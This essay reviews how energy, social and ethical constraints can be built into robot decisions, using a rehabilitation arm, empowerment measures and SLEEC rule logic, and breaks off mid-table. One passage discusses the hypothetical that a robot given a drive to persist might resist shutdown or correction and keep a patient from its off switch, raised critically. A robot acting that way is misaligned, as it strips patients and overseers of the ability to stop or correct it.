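# Normative Responsibility in Robots: Building Energy, Social and Ethical Constraints into Their Decisions

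## What it means for a robot's decision to be bound by energy, social norms and ethics

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and exerts physical force on them through motors, grippers or wheels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that the typical industrial robot still follows a fixed script in a tightly controlled space. A robot that works among people has to choose its movements as it goes, and some of its options will hurt someone, get in someone's way or override a decision that is someone else's to make. Normative responsibility means what such a robot, or the people who answer for it, ought to do or prevent, as distinct from what the robot merely causes. The practical problem is how to build these obligations into the process that selects the robot's next movement.

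*Fundamentals of Physical AI* (Salehi, 2025) builds a theory of machine intelligence around the example of a robot that supports a patient's arm while she relearns to lift it after an injury, though Salehi tested only a simulated arm. If the patient slows down halfway through a lift and says she wants a break, the robot can finish the lift, hold the arm where it is, or lower it.

One limit on a robot's choice of action is force. A rehabilitation robot must stay within clinical limits on force, range and intensity, as the review *Physical AI* (2026) notes, but it must also challenge the patient enough for the therapy to work, so the right amount of force is rarely the smallest. Another limit is how people expect to be handled. A good physiotherapist waits when a patient hesitates, and Salehi wants the robot to do the same, leading the arm without forcing it. A robot that ignores this expectation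 may lose the patient's trust even if it injures nobody.

The patient also has rights, above all a say in what happens to her body. *Distribution of Responsibility During the Usage of AI-Based Exoskeletons* (2024) describes how one project, AiBle, provides for this. Its exoskeleton, a powered frame that the patient wears on the arm, sends the therapist sensor readings and suggestions about the exercises. The therapist talks to the patient and then makes the final decision, with the patient's approval.

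Salehi describes the robot's decisions as "energetically, socially, and ethically bound". The phrase fairly describes the goal, but the limits it covers work in quite different ways. To see the differences, one has to look at how the robot reaches a decision.

### The decision loop, and where a limit can enter it

Sifakis (2026) describes a general version of the loop in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. The robot uses sensor readings to estimate its situation, for example, that the arm is at shoulder height and slowing while resistance rises. It then predicts what could happen after each movement it could make, including events it does not control, such as the patient pulling away. It uses these predictions to choose a plan, carries out only the first step, then senses again and repeats the process. The parts of this loop run at different speeds. Salehi's simulated robot reads contact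 force a thousand times a second and depth images only sixty times, so the robot can apply a limit based on force alone sooner than one that needs depth images.

Designers can put a limit in at five places.

- The body. Soft joints and weak motors cap what the robot can do to the arm, whatever the software commands.
- The motor controller. Engineers describe its behaviour by its impedance, meaning how stiffly, and with how much damping, a joint or hand resists a push. Salehi's arm acts like a spring with a stiffness between 2,000 and 10,000 newtons per metre. If the patient's hand lags one centimetre behind the target position, the softest setting pulls on it with 20 newtons and the stiffest with 100. The stretched spring holds 0.1 joules in the soft case and 0.5 in the stiff one, and that energy can go into her arm if her resistance suddenly gives way. An energetic constraint limits quantities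 of this sort: the energy a robot stores, uses or passes to a person or object.
- The planner, which is the software that searches for a sequence of actions reaching the goal. It can discard any path that takes the shoulder past its safe range, or any path that carries on after the patient has said stop.
- A separate checker, often called an ethical governor, which examines a proposed action and can block or replace it before the robot moves. Salehi's design has something similar, a module of rules and values that runs alongside the decision system.
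- The trained model. If the robot learned its behaviour from data, its trainers can penalise rough or intrusive movements until the model seldom proposes them. Seldom is not never, which is a reason to keep a checker as well.

Limits close to the robot's body are fast and hard to bypass, but they use very little information. An elastic joint yields to force in the same way whether the patient is tired, frightened or sneezing. The planner and the checker can take account of the word "stop", but only if the speech recogniser picks it up.

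### What physics forbids and what people forbid

Sifakis distinguishes physical constraints from norms, which an agent can break. Concrete barriers across a road stop a car, but a driver can go through a red light and may be fined for it. Norms in this sense classify possible actions as permitted, required or prohibited.

By this definition, the clinical force limit is mostly a norm, even though it is stated in newtons. A strong motor can put 100 newtons through a shoulder that a doctor thinks should take 30. An engineer can turn the norm into a physical limit by fitting a motor that cannot exceed 30, so that no software bug or faulty reading can make the robot pull harder. But then the robot also cannot pull harder on the rare occasion when it should. Salehi expects it to steady a patient who stumbles, for example, and that may take more than 30 newtons.

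Designers can rarely turn social and ethical norms into physical limits in this way. No motor can make a robot unable to ignore a patient's request for a break. The closest option is a button that cuts the power, which lets the patient physically stop the robot but leaves her arm unsupported in mid-air.

### Constraints and costs

Once a designer has decided that something is a norm, they must also choose whether the software should treat it as a constraint or a penalty. A constraint rules out an action regardless of its benefits, whereas large enough benefits can outweigh a penalty.

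Suppose the planner scores two options for the patient who wants a break. Finishing the lift has a therapeutic value of 10, and lowering the arm has a value of 4. These numbers are invented, and designers often have to invent theirs too. If the designer subtracts a penalty of 5 for overriding her request, finishing scores 5, which beats 4, and the robot carries on. With a penalty of 7, finishing scores 3, so the robot lowers the arm. But if a new treatment protocol later raises the value of a full lift to 12, finishing scores 5 and wins again, although nobody made any decision about consent. If the designer instead treats her request as a constraint, the planner removes "finish the lift" before it compares scores, so the lift's value makes no difference.

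Let G(a) be the gain from action a, V(a) the size of its violation (zero if there is none) and w the weight on violations. A planner that penalizes violations picks the action with the highest G(a) − w·V(a), while a planner that treats them as constraints picks the action with the highest G(a) among those with V(a) = 0. With a very large w, the first planner behaves like the second, as long as the designer knows how large the gains can get.

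Neither constraints nor penalties suit every norm. A constraint can't help the robot choose when every available action violates a norm, whereas penalties still let it rank the bad options. Both also depend on detecting violations. If the speech recogniser misses the word "stop", V is zero for finishing the lift, so even the strictest constraint allows it.

Sifakis also treats norms in two ways. A general passage describes breaking a norm for better performance, at the risk of a sanction, as a classic trade-off, so the norm can be outweighed. In the later example of a self-driving car, running a red light is ruled out. Both treatments seem reasonable in context, but a programmer has to choose one for each norm.

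### Why a safe movement can be the wrong act

Now suppose the robot does finish the lift, gently applying 12 newtons at a modest speed and staying well inside the shoulder's range. It passes every safety check. Salehi says a robot can "act correctly and still be wrong" if it forces a movement when the patient is ready for a break.

A robot can pass its safety checks and still wrong a patient. The checks use force, position and speed, but whether the robot wronged her depends on what she had agreed to, whether she had withdrawn her agreement and who was entitled to decide. A lift that would otherwise be therapy overrides her refusal if she said no five seconds earlier, even when the robot applies the same force.

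More sensitive touch would be of limited help. Salehi suggests that the robot can gauge the patient's state through tension, rhythm and resistance, but acknowledges that rising resistance could mean growing muscle or an overloaded arm. Even a perfect measure of fatigue would not show whether the patient consents to continuing, since some exhausted patients want one more try and others have had enough while still feeling fine.

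A robot may also do the right thing and still cause harm, as when it bruises the patient's arm by gripping it hard to stop her falling.

Another question is who should decide. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives the example of a robot that is competent to choose what a person should eat next. The person would probably still prefer to choose for herself, and with good reason. Similarly, if AiBle's exoskeleton software one day suggests better exercises than the therapist would, that alone will not give it the authority to impose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the point more generally, describing technical AI safety as closely related to AI ethics but not identical to it.

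### Four senses of "responsible"

If the robot strains the patient's shoulder, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean several things by "responsible". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Four senses matter here, leaving aside legal liability, which they treat separately. The table applies them to a case in which a technician set the force limit too high.

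| Sense | Who has it in this case | Could a machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The robot and the technician, among others | Yes |
| Having a duty | The manufacturer, the clinic and the technician, each for different things | Only in the thin sense of having a task |
| Having to give an account | The technician, if another setting was a real option and the strain was foreseeable | No |
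| Deserving blame | The technician, if the setting also fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care | No |

Causing is the easiest condition to meet. On the test Porter and colleagues adopt, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, so one injury can have many causes. Causing harm is not enough for blame. A technician who followed the manufacturer's manual, and had no way of knowing that the manual was wrong, caused the strain and does not deserve blame for it. (Their vocabulary can mislead. They call having to give an account "attributability" and keep "accountability" for deserving blame.)

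The view in the last column of the table rests on one argument: an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise, so it is not a voluntary actor and cannot owe or deserve anything. Engineers can give a robot tasks, and the robot can log why it moved, which is useful evidence, but the people who built and deployed it still have to answer for the movement.

Moor's classification helps show how much a machine can do without crossing that line. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad effects, and Moor counts even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like a cash machine that limits withdrawals or a rehabilitation arm with soft joints. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situations and work out what to do when principles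 conflict. Such an agent could represent the patient's refusal as a refusal and weigh it against the therapist's plan. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and thinks roboticists should not settle for implicit ones. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, judges that most current AI applications, including self-driving cars, are implicit agents, and that explicit agents are still largely a research programme.

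The first three kinds can all cause harm without being moral agents in the full sense. Moor concludes that people could hold such robots causally responsible and then repair them. An explicit agent would be better at picking the right act, but on Porter and colleagues' argument it would no more deserve blame than the cash machine does. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all. That may well be correct, but it changes little here, because things without agency, such as storms, can also cause harm.

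The public may not share the philosophers' view that machines can be given tasks but not blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports an experiment on bail decisions in which participants assigned blame and causal responsibility to AI programs and humans to a similar degree, but assigned tasks and obligations more to the humans. Bail software is very different from a robot arm, so the finding may not apply to robots. If it does, a clinic could find it easy to let the robot take the blame. In *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, Moon, Cunha and colleagues hold firmly that responsibility in robotics is human responsibility. However, when a learning machine behaves in a way no one expected, it can be hard to find a person who meets the conditions for responsibility, a difficulty known as the responsibility gap.

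### Where the norms could come from

Even if the duties stay with people and the robot has only limits and tasks, someone must decide how to build the limits in. In the situated approach, right action arises mainly from how the robot's body interacts with its present circumstances. Salehi holds a strong version, in which the ethics comes from six features of the embodied machine itself, including its body and its sensitivity to context. In the rule-based approach, people write the norms and the robot applies them, usually in the planner or the governor. In value learning, the robot infers what people want or forbid from their behaviour, corrections or judgements, and the trained model encodes the norms. One robot can combine all three approaches, for instance with a soft arm, a written rule to stop on request, and a learned estimate of when a particular patient gets tired.

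## Whether responsible behaviour can arise from the robot's body and situation

The situated approach is the most ambitious of the three. If a robot's body and circumstances could lead it to act well, designers would have far fewer norms to write down, and the robot would have less to learn from people. Salehi argues for this approach at length and supports it with a simulation, so readers can check how well the idea works.

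The theory rests on six "fundamentals". Embodiment means that the robot has a material body whose shape, weight and springiness help control its movement. Sensory perception turns pressure, light and sound into an estimate of what is happening. Motor competence is the ability to adjust a movement while making it. Learning changes the robot's settings through experience. Autonomy means that the robot regulates itself within limits. Context sensitivity lets it respond differently to the same physical signal in different circumstances.

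Salehi thinks that energy, perception, action, learning, autonomy and context form a closed loop, and writes it as an equation in which the system's intelligence at the next moment is a function of all six. Salehi does not define the function, so the equation expresses little more than the idea that all these things depend on one another.

Salehi calls the robot's decisions "energetically, socially, and ethically bound" and locates these constraints in its contact with the patient. On this view, ethics is "a structural property" of the machine, not a set of rules added afterwards. The robot detects from resistance and effort when it is pulling too hard, and a movement that wastes energy or causes damage is unethical "in a functional sense".

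### The enactive and situated roots

This view comes from a tradition in cognitive science that rejects the idea of the mind as a planner that consults an internal model of the world and then issues commands. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes the tradition's main branches. Enactivism, which Francisco Varela and colleagues introduced in 1991, holds that agents perceive by acting. For example, someone who turns their eyes to the left knows, without working it out, that the scene will shift to the right. Embodied cognition emphasises the body's role in thinking, and situated cognition adds the role of tools, activities and other people. In robotics, Rodney Brooks showed that machines could behave coherently without a central model, following the principle that "the world is its own best model".

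This tradition's account of norms is its most relevant part for a theory of responsibility. A living thing has to keep itself going, so its actions can succeed or fail by a standard that nobody gave it. A bacterium that swims away from its food is making a mistake, even if no one observes it. Rafiee and Sutton contrast this with standards imposed from outside, such as the labels people write to train an image classifier. They distinguish whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from the system itself.

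A robot that passed both tests would still not be responsible, because responsibility concerns what one agent owes another. The bacterium's standard covers only what is good for the bacterium. The patient's shoulder is not part of the robot, so a similar standard for the robot would not by itself cover what it owes the patient. Anyone who wants to derive ethics from embodiment has to explain how a concern for oneself leads to obligations to others. In Salehi's theory, the link is energy, because a robot that learns to economise on it has "a built in bias in favor of gentle, moderate interaction".

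### What the simulated arm did

Salehi's virtual arm has three segments and an effective mass of 1 kilogram, the mass someone would feel if they pushed its tip. The simulated patient pushes on it with forces of 5 to 15 newtons, about the weight of 0.5 to 1.5 litres of water. Salehi compares a rigid arm, a soft arm and an adaptive arm that can vary its stiffness between 3,000 and 8,000 newtons per metre and its damping between 10 and 40 newton-seconds per metre.

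The adaptive arm learns from the energy it exchanges with the patient in each cycle of movement:

E = ∫ F(t) · v(t) dt

Here F is the contact force, v is the speed of the arm's tip, and the integral runs over one cycle. E is the arm's only measure of success. The software gives more weight to the current stiffness and damping if E falls below the average of recent cycles, and less if E rises.

Over 100 cycles, the energy per cycle fell from 1.6 to 0.82 joules, with the steepest drop in the first 15. The arm's deviation from a smooth reference path shrank from 4.1 to 1.4 millimetres. After unexpected pushes of 8 newtons, the arm returned to a steady state in about 0.35 seconds. When Salehi froze the adaptation, the errors and energy losses grew again, which suggests that the learning rule contributed to these improvements.

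The social part of the experiment used stable, tired and unstable patients. A tired patient's arm was 20 percent less stiff and reacted 80 milliseconds later. The software classified the patient's state correctly about 93 percent of the time, and the robot pushed with about 1.2 newtons less force on a tired patient. Salehi interprets this as the physical core of social sensitivity.

### Checking the numbers

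Some of these figures are probably in the wrong order. Salehi writes that the adaptive arm "reduces" the variance of its joint torques from 0.14 to 0.28, which is an increase. The same passage describes energy loss as falling from 0.48 joules to 1 joule in a bullet list, but from 1.0 to 0.48 in the running text. The variance probably halved, but the paper leaves this unresolved.

The check on the energy figures also fails. Salehi treats the energy as if the arm's spring stored it, and points out that 1 joule at a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre corresponds to a plausible stretch of 2 centimetres. But a spring stretched that far pulls with 100 newtons. A steady push of 15 newtons would stretch it by 3 millimetres and store about 0.02 joules. For the spring's force to reach 100 newtons, the patient would have to push and pull with the full 15 newtons about 11 times a second, matching the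 arm's natural frequency, while the damping was close to its minimum. If the patient's force varied between 5 and 15 newtons without changing direction, the spring's force would peak at about 45 newtons, even at that frequency and damping.

The implied stretch also does not match the path errors. By the same method, Salehi calculates a stretch of 25 millimetres at the start of learning and 18 millimetres at the end, but the arm strayed from its path by only 4.1 and 1.4 millimetres.

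The energy figures may still be right, in which case the check is mistaken. The formula measures work over a whole cycle, and a patient who resists with 10 newtons over 16 centimetres of movement accounts for 1.6 joules without resonance.

The results show less than Salehi concludes. Salehi interprets the 0.35-second recovery as autonomy, but a 1-kilogram mass on an ordinary spring, with damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre, loses 97 percent of its wobble in that time with no learning involved. The 93 percent score is respectable, and the stated margin of 3 points is about right for 300 samples. However, the software sorted patients into three categories using thresholds, and the designer had set both. Real patients get tired in messier ways, and some stiffen up.

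Salehi also concludes that all six fundamentals are necessary. The tests varied the arm's stiffness, froze the adaptation and scrambled the timing of the signals, but none removed a single fundamental, such as context sensitivity, while keeping the other five. The experiment is decent evidence that an arm can learn smoother contact by saving energy, but because the simulated patient never refuses anything, it has very little bearing on whether the arm would respect a patient's decision.

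### From low energy to right action

Suppose a 70-kilogram patient is standing and holding on to the robot when her knees give way. If she drops 0.2 metres before the robot stops her, her fall releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.2 ≈ 137 joules, more than 160 times the energy of one cycle of Salehi's trained arm. The robot has to absorb whatever part of that energy her legs do not, but it absorbs none if it lets go.

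A robot that followed only the energy rule would therefore register the catch as a terrible cycle and give less weight to the settings that made it possible. After a few falls, it would be worse at catching people. (If the software counted absorbed energy as a saving instead, the robot would learn to favour collapses, which is hardly better.)

Salehi clearly wants the robot to catch her, but the learning rule gives it no reason to, and the simulation did not test the idea. The largest sudden disturbance in the simulation was 8 newtons, while holding up a 70-kilogram person takes nearly 700.

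A possible defence is that Salehi lets the robot use only as much energy "as is necessary for stabilization", and catching the patient is necessary to keep her upright. This gets the right answer, but energy does not provide the goal, so someone still has to decide that keeping the patient on her feet matters more than sparing the motors. Salehi's suggestion that an action is justifiable if it maintains the stability of the overall system has the same problem, because measuring forces won't settle where the boundary of the system should go. Letting the patient drop counts as a failure if the system includes her, but it may be the most stable thing to do if the system is the robot alone.

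Energy use is also a poor guide in the opposite direction, because many wrongs take very little energy. A robot uses almost none when it parks in a doorway and keeps a patient from leaving, or when it loosely holds her wrist against her will. Insults, surveillance and broken promises also require almost no mechanical work, so a robot that tries to save energy would have no particular reason to avoid any of them.

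### The norms that designers put in

Not exercising at all would use the least energy. Salehi's arm does not end up doing this because it starts from a gently specified path, although a summary of the same experiment says no trajectory is specified. Someone decided how far and how fast the patient's arm should move, which is most of what a therapist decides.

The designer made other choices of the same kind. Salehi deliberately chose a stiffness range that would keep the arm responsive. The range is in effect a constraint, since learning cannot take the arm past 8,000 newtons per metre, whereas energy is a quantity the software tries to keep low. The thresholds that separate a tired patient from a stable one and the rule that lower energy counts as success are also design decisions. All of these are sensible, but they are in the machine only because the designer put them there, much as a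 thermostat holds a temperature that someone else has set.

Salehi's diagrams also include the module of rules and values that runs alongside the decision system, labelled "Rule/Value Model". The paper does not explain where the module's principles come from. They can't come from saving energy, because then the module would add nothing. Salehi later concedes that learning needs feedback on ethical compatibility as well as on efficiency. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that the architecture already contained the ethics.

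For the arm, the answer to Rafiee and Sutton's first question is yes, because it scores its own cycles, but the answer to the second is no, because its designer supplied the scoring rule. The arm also differs from the bacterium in a way that matters to enactivists, since a bacterium that keeps failing dies, while a wasteful arm keeps running.

### What the body does contribute

Salehi's best reply is to drop the claim about where norms come from and keep a more modest one, that a well-designed body limits the harm a bad decision can do. If the speech recogniser misses the word "stop" and the arm carries on at half a metre per second, it has 0.125 joules of kinetic energy with an effective mass of 1 kilogram, compared with 2.5 joules at 20 kilograms. Injury research has to establish how much a person can safely take, but the lighter arm carries much less energy when the software makes a mistake.

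The protection a soft body gives works even when the software has misjudged the situation. *Bioinspired Soft Machines*, a review of robots made from flexible materials, describes how soft bodies adapt passively to their surroundings, with little sensing or control.

The body also gives the robot information. The 1.2-newton drop in force for a tired patient was small, but a robot without a sense of touch could not have made it in the same way. Salehi is right that much of what matters in physical care shows up first through contact.

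Softness has a price, though. The compliance that protects the patient from a bad push makes the robot worse at holding her up.

Salehi also argues that no fixed set of rules can cover an open world and that the robot needs judgement. This is close to moral particularism, the view that no general principle settles every case. This view may be true, but it does not justify the energy rule. A person who judges case by case still has to notice that a refusal matters, and the simulated arm cannot notice this.

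### Giving the robot something to lose

If part of the problem is that the arm has no stake in what happens, one remedy is to give it one. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as an overarching goal of its own. Living things pursue this goal through homeostasis, which keeps body states such as temperature compatible with life. Man and Damasio propose building soft robots that do something similar. Such a robot might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would give it a way to evaluate its behaviour and perhaps to care about what it does.

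An agent can care about itself without caring about others. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain how care for oneself could lead to care for others.

1. A physical robot is vulnerable, because events can damage its sensors, its motors or the software that chooses its actions. It is also mortal, in the sense that there are states from which it can't recover by its own efforts.
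2. To stay away from those states for a long time in an unpredictable world, the robot has to keep many future options open.
3. Other agents can expand or destroy those options, so the robot gains by keeping dependable partners able to act.
4. The robot's control over its own body is imperfect too, so the line between itself and a partner it can predict and coordinate with is a matter of degree. The robot may come to treat the partner's condition as part of what it has to maintain.

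The third step is plausible for partners who are useful to the robot. But a patient recovering from a stroke can't repair or recharge the robot, and if she does badly the clinic will send another patient. Care based on mutual dependence is weakest towards people with little to offer, who are the people care robots are mainly meant to help. The fourth step could help here because the patient doesn't have to be useful, but she does have to be predictable, which is often difficult for people who are sick and frightened.

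Some experimental evidence comes from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), which studied simulated agents that had to regulate their own internal states. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state fed directly into the agent's, so the partner's distress became its own. Across three simple environments, helping arose only in the coupled condition.

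Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result in their favour, but it seems to support a narrower conclusion. Every agent had its own state to look after, and those in the first condition could also see that their partners were in trouble, yet they did not help. Agents helped once the researchers connected the partner's distress to the agent's own drive, and that connection is a norm the researchers supplied.

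In another experiment, an agent that maximises the variety of its own future paths gave up some freedom of movement so that a simulated pet could move more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it did this when its representation of the world included the pet's states as well as its own. Here too, the designers decided what the representation would include.

Coupling would also be hard to transfer to a clinic. Yoshida and Man's agents could learn to read a partner's outward signs of emotion, but this relied on the assumption that the partner's body worked somewhat like their own. A robot with a battery and gearboxes has little basis for inferring how a sore shoulder feels. Distress is also no better than fatigue as a guide to consent. Since useful exercises often hurt, a robot that shared the patient's discomfort might end an exercise too early.

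Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. This answer is speculative, but the risk is concrete for a rehabilitation robot. The off switch is the patient's last protection, and a robot with this drive would have a reason to keep her from using it.

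A further problem is that people could wrong a robot that had real feelings. *Artificial consciousness*, a paper on whether ethical machines need consciousness, mentions a proposal to halt research on conscious machines until 2050 because the machines might suffer.

### Keeping people's options open

Christov-Moore and colleagues measure a robot's future options with a quantity called empowerment. A designer can also use it to measure a person's options, which leads to a different proposal that doesn't require the robot to be mortal or have feelings.

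Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures this kind of preparedness. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, or in plainer terms, the amount of influence the agent could have on the world that it would also be able to perceive. In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in state r is

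max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | r)

where A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the sensor reading afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how many bits S′ reveals about A. The maximum runs over all the ways p(a) of choosing among the actions. It therefore depends on what the agent could do and not on what it will do. An agent can score highly for standing where it could jump off a cliff, without ever jumping. When each action has one definite outcome, the formula reduces to log₂ N, where N is the number of outcomes that the agent can tell apart.

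Suppose a patient on a small grid can stay where she is or move one square north, south, east or west. Walls and robots block her way, and she senses only which square she is in.

| Where the patient is | Squares she can be in after one step | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| A corridor one square wide | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| The same corridor, with the robot in the next square | 2 | 1 bit |
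| A dead end, with the robot blocking the only way out | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises a person's empowerment will back away from her in a corridor and will not trap her in a dead end. It needs no rule about blocking people and no definition of "trapped". Empowerment also falls when the results of her actions are unpredictable. If the robot pushed her to a random position whatever she chose, she might end up in many places, but her empowerment would be zero because her choices would make no difference.

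Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, base a proposal for robot conduct on this measure. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani object that such laws depend on words like "harm". A robot has to connect these words to its sensor readings, and even lawyers argue about them. Software handles language far better now than in 2017, but people still disagree about what counts as harm.

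Three versions of empowerment replace the Three Laws of Robotics. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to stay in working order. The human's empowerment gives the robot a reason to protect people and keep out of their way. Transfer empowerment measures how much the human's actions can affect what the robot senses, so it favours staying where the person can influence the robot and reacting to her predictably.

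Simple demonstrations suggest that responsible behaviour can arise from a robot's body and situation. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path. The beam is harmless to the robot, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment moves into the beam to let her pass. It has a reason to do this only when she is close enough to use the gap. Salge and Polani also describe a physical robot that was hard-coded to follow a person around a room. It kept its own empowerment high while following, and so stayed out of a narrow passage.

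Empowerment handles the earlier counterexamples much better than energy does. A patient on the floor with a broken hip can do less than one who is standing, so a robot that looks a few seconds ahead has a reason to catch her, however much energy that takes, and it also has a reason to get out of the doorway.

The calculated empowerment depends heavily on how far ahead the robot looks. If the robot stands three squares from the patient in a long corridor, a one-step calculation puts her empowerment at 1.58 bits whether it is there or not. With three steps, she could reach seven squares without the robot and six with it, so her empowerment drops from 2.81 to 2.58 bits. The computation grows quickly with longer horizons. Five possible moves over ten steps, for example, make nearly ten million sequences. A plaster cast removes options for weeks so that the patient has more of them later, and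 a robot that looks only a few seconds ahead would count the cast as a harm. Salge and Polani accept this limitation and consider the method best suited to short-term interference.

Sometimes people want fewer options. A sleeping patient has very little influence over her surroundings, and she would not want a robot to restore it.

The designer also has to decide which of the patient's abilities to include in the model. If it includes only her position, the robot will protect her mobility but not her ability to see the clock or talk to a visitor. Salge and Polani point out that modelling the human's sensors differently changes what the robot protects.

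The designer must also decide how to combine the three versions. If human empowerment always came first, the robot could nearly always find some tiny improvement to make to it, so the other two would almost never have any effect. Salge and Polani therefore discuss weighted sums. In a computer game that used one, a companion character first saved itself while the player took minor damage, then killed the two enemies who were attacking them. This may have been the best outcome for the player, who kept an ally, but Asimov's ordering would not allow it. The example also shows that an agent's options count only if the designer includes them, and the enemies' options were left out. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the research to whole groups of agents, but how much weight each member's options should get remains an open question.

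Salge and Polani do not offer empowerment as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and it does not ensure that a robot respects a patient's refusal. Transfer empowerment favours a robot that responds reliably to what the patient does, but it is measured as channel capacity, which depends only on how reliably her actions make a difference, not on which action leads to which result. A robot that halts whenever she says "go" and speeds up whenever she says "stop" therefore scores exactly as well as one that does the reverse. Someone still has to tell the robot what "stop" means and that she is entitled to say it.

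## Choosing the norms and writing them as rules

The most direct way to give a robot a norm is to write it as a rule. The best-known attempt is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws, which he first set out in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

Asimov's laws can leave the robot with no permitted action when the rehabilitation patient wants a break. If the robot predicts that skipping the rest of the session will set back her recovery, then stopping allows harm through inaction. The First Law outranks obedience, so the robot has to ignore her and carry on. But carrying on hurts her, which the First Law also forbids. The laws don't specify how large or how likely a harm has to be to count.

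Asimov based plots on these gaps. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear, because the truth would hurt their feelings. In "Runaround", a robot circles a pool of selenium because its drive to obey a casually worded order exactly balances its drive to avoid danger. The laws look like constraints in a fixed order of priority, but the robot in that story treats them as penalties to weigh against each other.

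The laws also omit details a programmer needs, such as what the robot can sense, which events trigger a duty and how soon the robot must act. Engineers who write norms for real robots now start with these details.

### The SLEEC procedure

In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for turning general principles into rules for a particular robot, which they called SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process that covers the whole development of the machine. Its example is ALMI, a mobile robot with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall or a fire.

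1. List what the robot can detect and do. Some capabilities raise norms, as a camera does for privacy. Some norms also demand capabilities: a robot that can detect a fall ought to be able to call someone.
2. Gather the norms. The team draws on law, technical standards, professional codes and custom, and consults lawyers, ethicists, engineers, regulators and the people who will live with the robot.
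3. Map each norm to a capability. No sensor can read autonomy, so the ALMI team uses the person's assent as a stand-in and detects it through speech recognition.
4. Write each rule as a trigger and a response, often with a deadline, and then add exceptions. At mealtimes ALMI must tell the user within ten minutes, unless she is busy with something private, in which case it reminds her later.
5. Check the rules against each other. Two rules conflict if the robot cannot always obey both, and one is redundant if obeying the other always satisfies it. The team also checks whether the whole set still permits something bad or forbids something the robot is there to do.
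6. Build the rules into the robot, both as training examples and as guards that run while it works, and verify a model of the robot against them.

If any step fails, the team returns to an earlier one. If the team cannot fix the problem, Calinescu and colleagues want it to cancel the robot, which they consider a good outcome.

A lot of moral content can be lost in the third step. For example, if a person says yes because the robot frightens her, the robot will still record that it respected her autonomy.

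### One rule, from principle to logic

Townsend and colleagues illustrate their method with a nursing-home resident who asks a robot to open the curtains. Respect for her autonomy favours doing what she asks. If she is undressed, though, people outside might see her, so privacy favours keeping the curtains closed and explaining why. But a refusal could make things worse for someone who is already very upset. The finished rule has two exceptions:

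When the resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. If she is undressed, it keeps them closed and tells her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate this pattern into ordinary propositional logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. "Open the curtains unless she is undressed" commits the robot only to opening them when she is dressed. Most listeners will assume that it must otherwise keep them closed, but a speaker could add "and if she is undressed, it depends" without contradiction. Each exception therefore needs its own "in which case" clause saying what the robot should do.

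With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes three lines:

- asked ∧ dressed → open
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

In general, let C₀ be the trigger, C₁ to Cₙ the exceptions in order, and O₀ to Oₙ the matching responses. The robot must carry out Oᵢ when C₀ to Cᵢ all hold and Cᵢ₊₁ does not. If all the conditions hold, it must carry out Oₙ. A later exception therefore has no effect unless every earlier one also applies. This is harmless in the curtain rule, since the robot opens the curtains for a dressed resident whether or not she is distressed, but it can cause trouble in other rules.

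### How a solver finds a contradiction

Suppose the manager of the home now adds a simpler rule, that the robot must always keep the curtains closed when a resident is undressed:

- ¬dressed → keep closed

The table shows what the robot should do when a resident asks it to open them.

| Dressed? | Highly distressed? | Curtain rule | Manager's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Open | – | Open |
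| Yes | Yes | Open | – | Open |
| No | No | Keep closed, explain | Keep closed | Keep closed, explain |
| No | Yes | Open | Keep closed | Contradiction |

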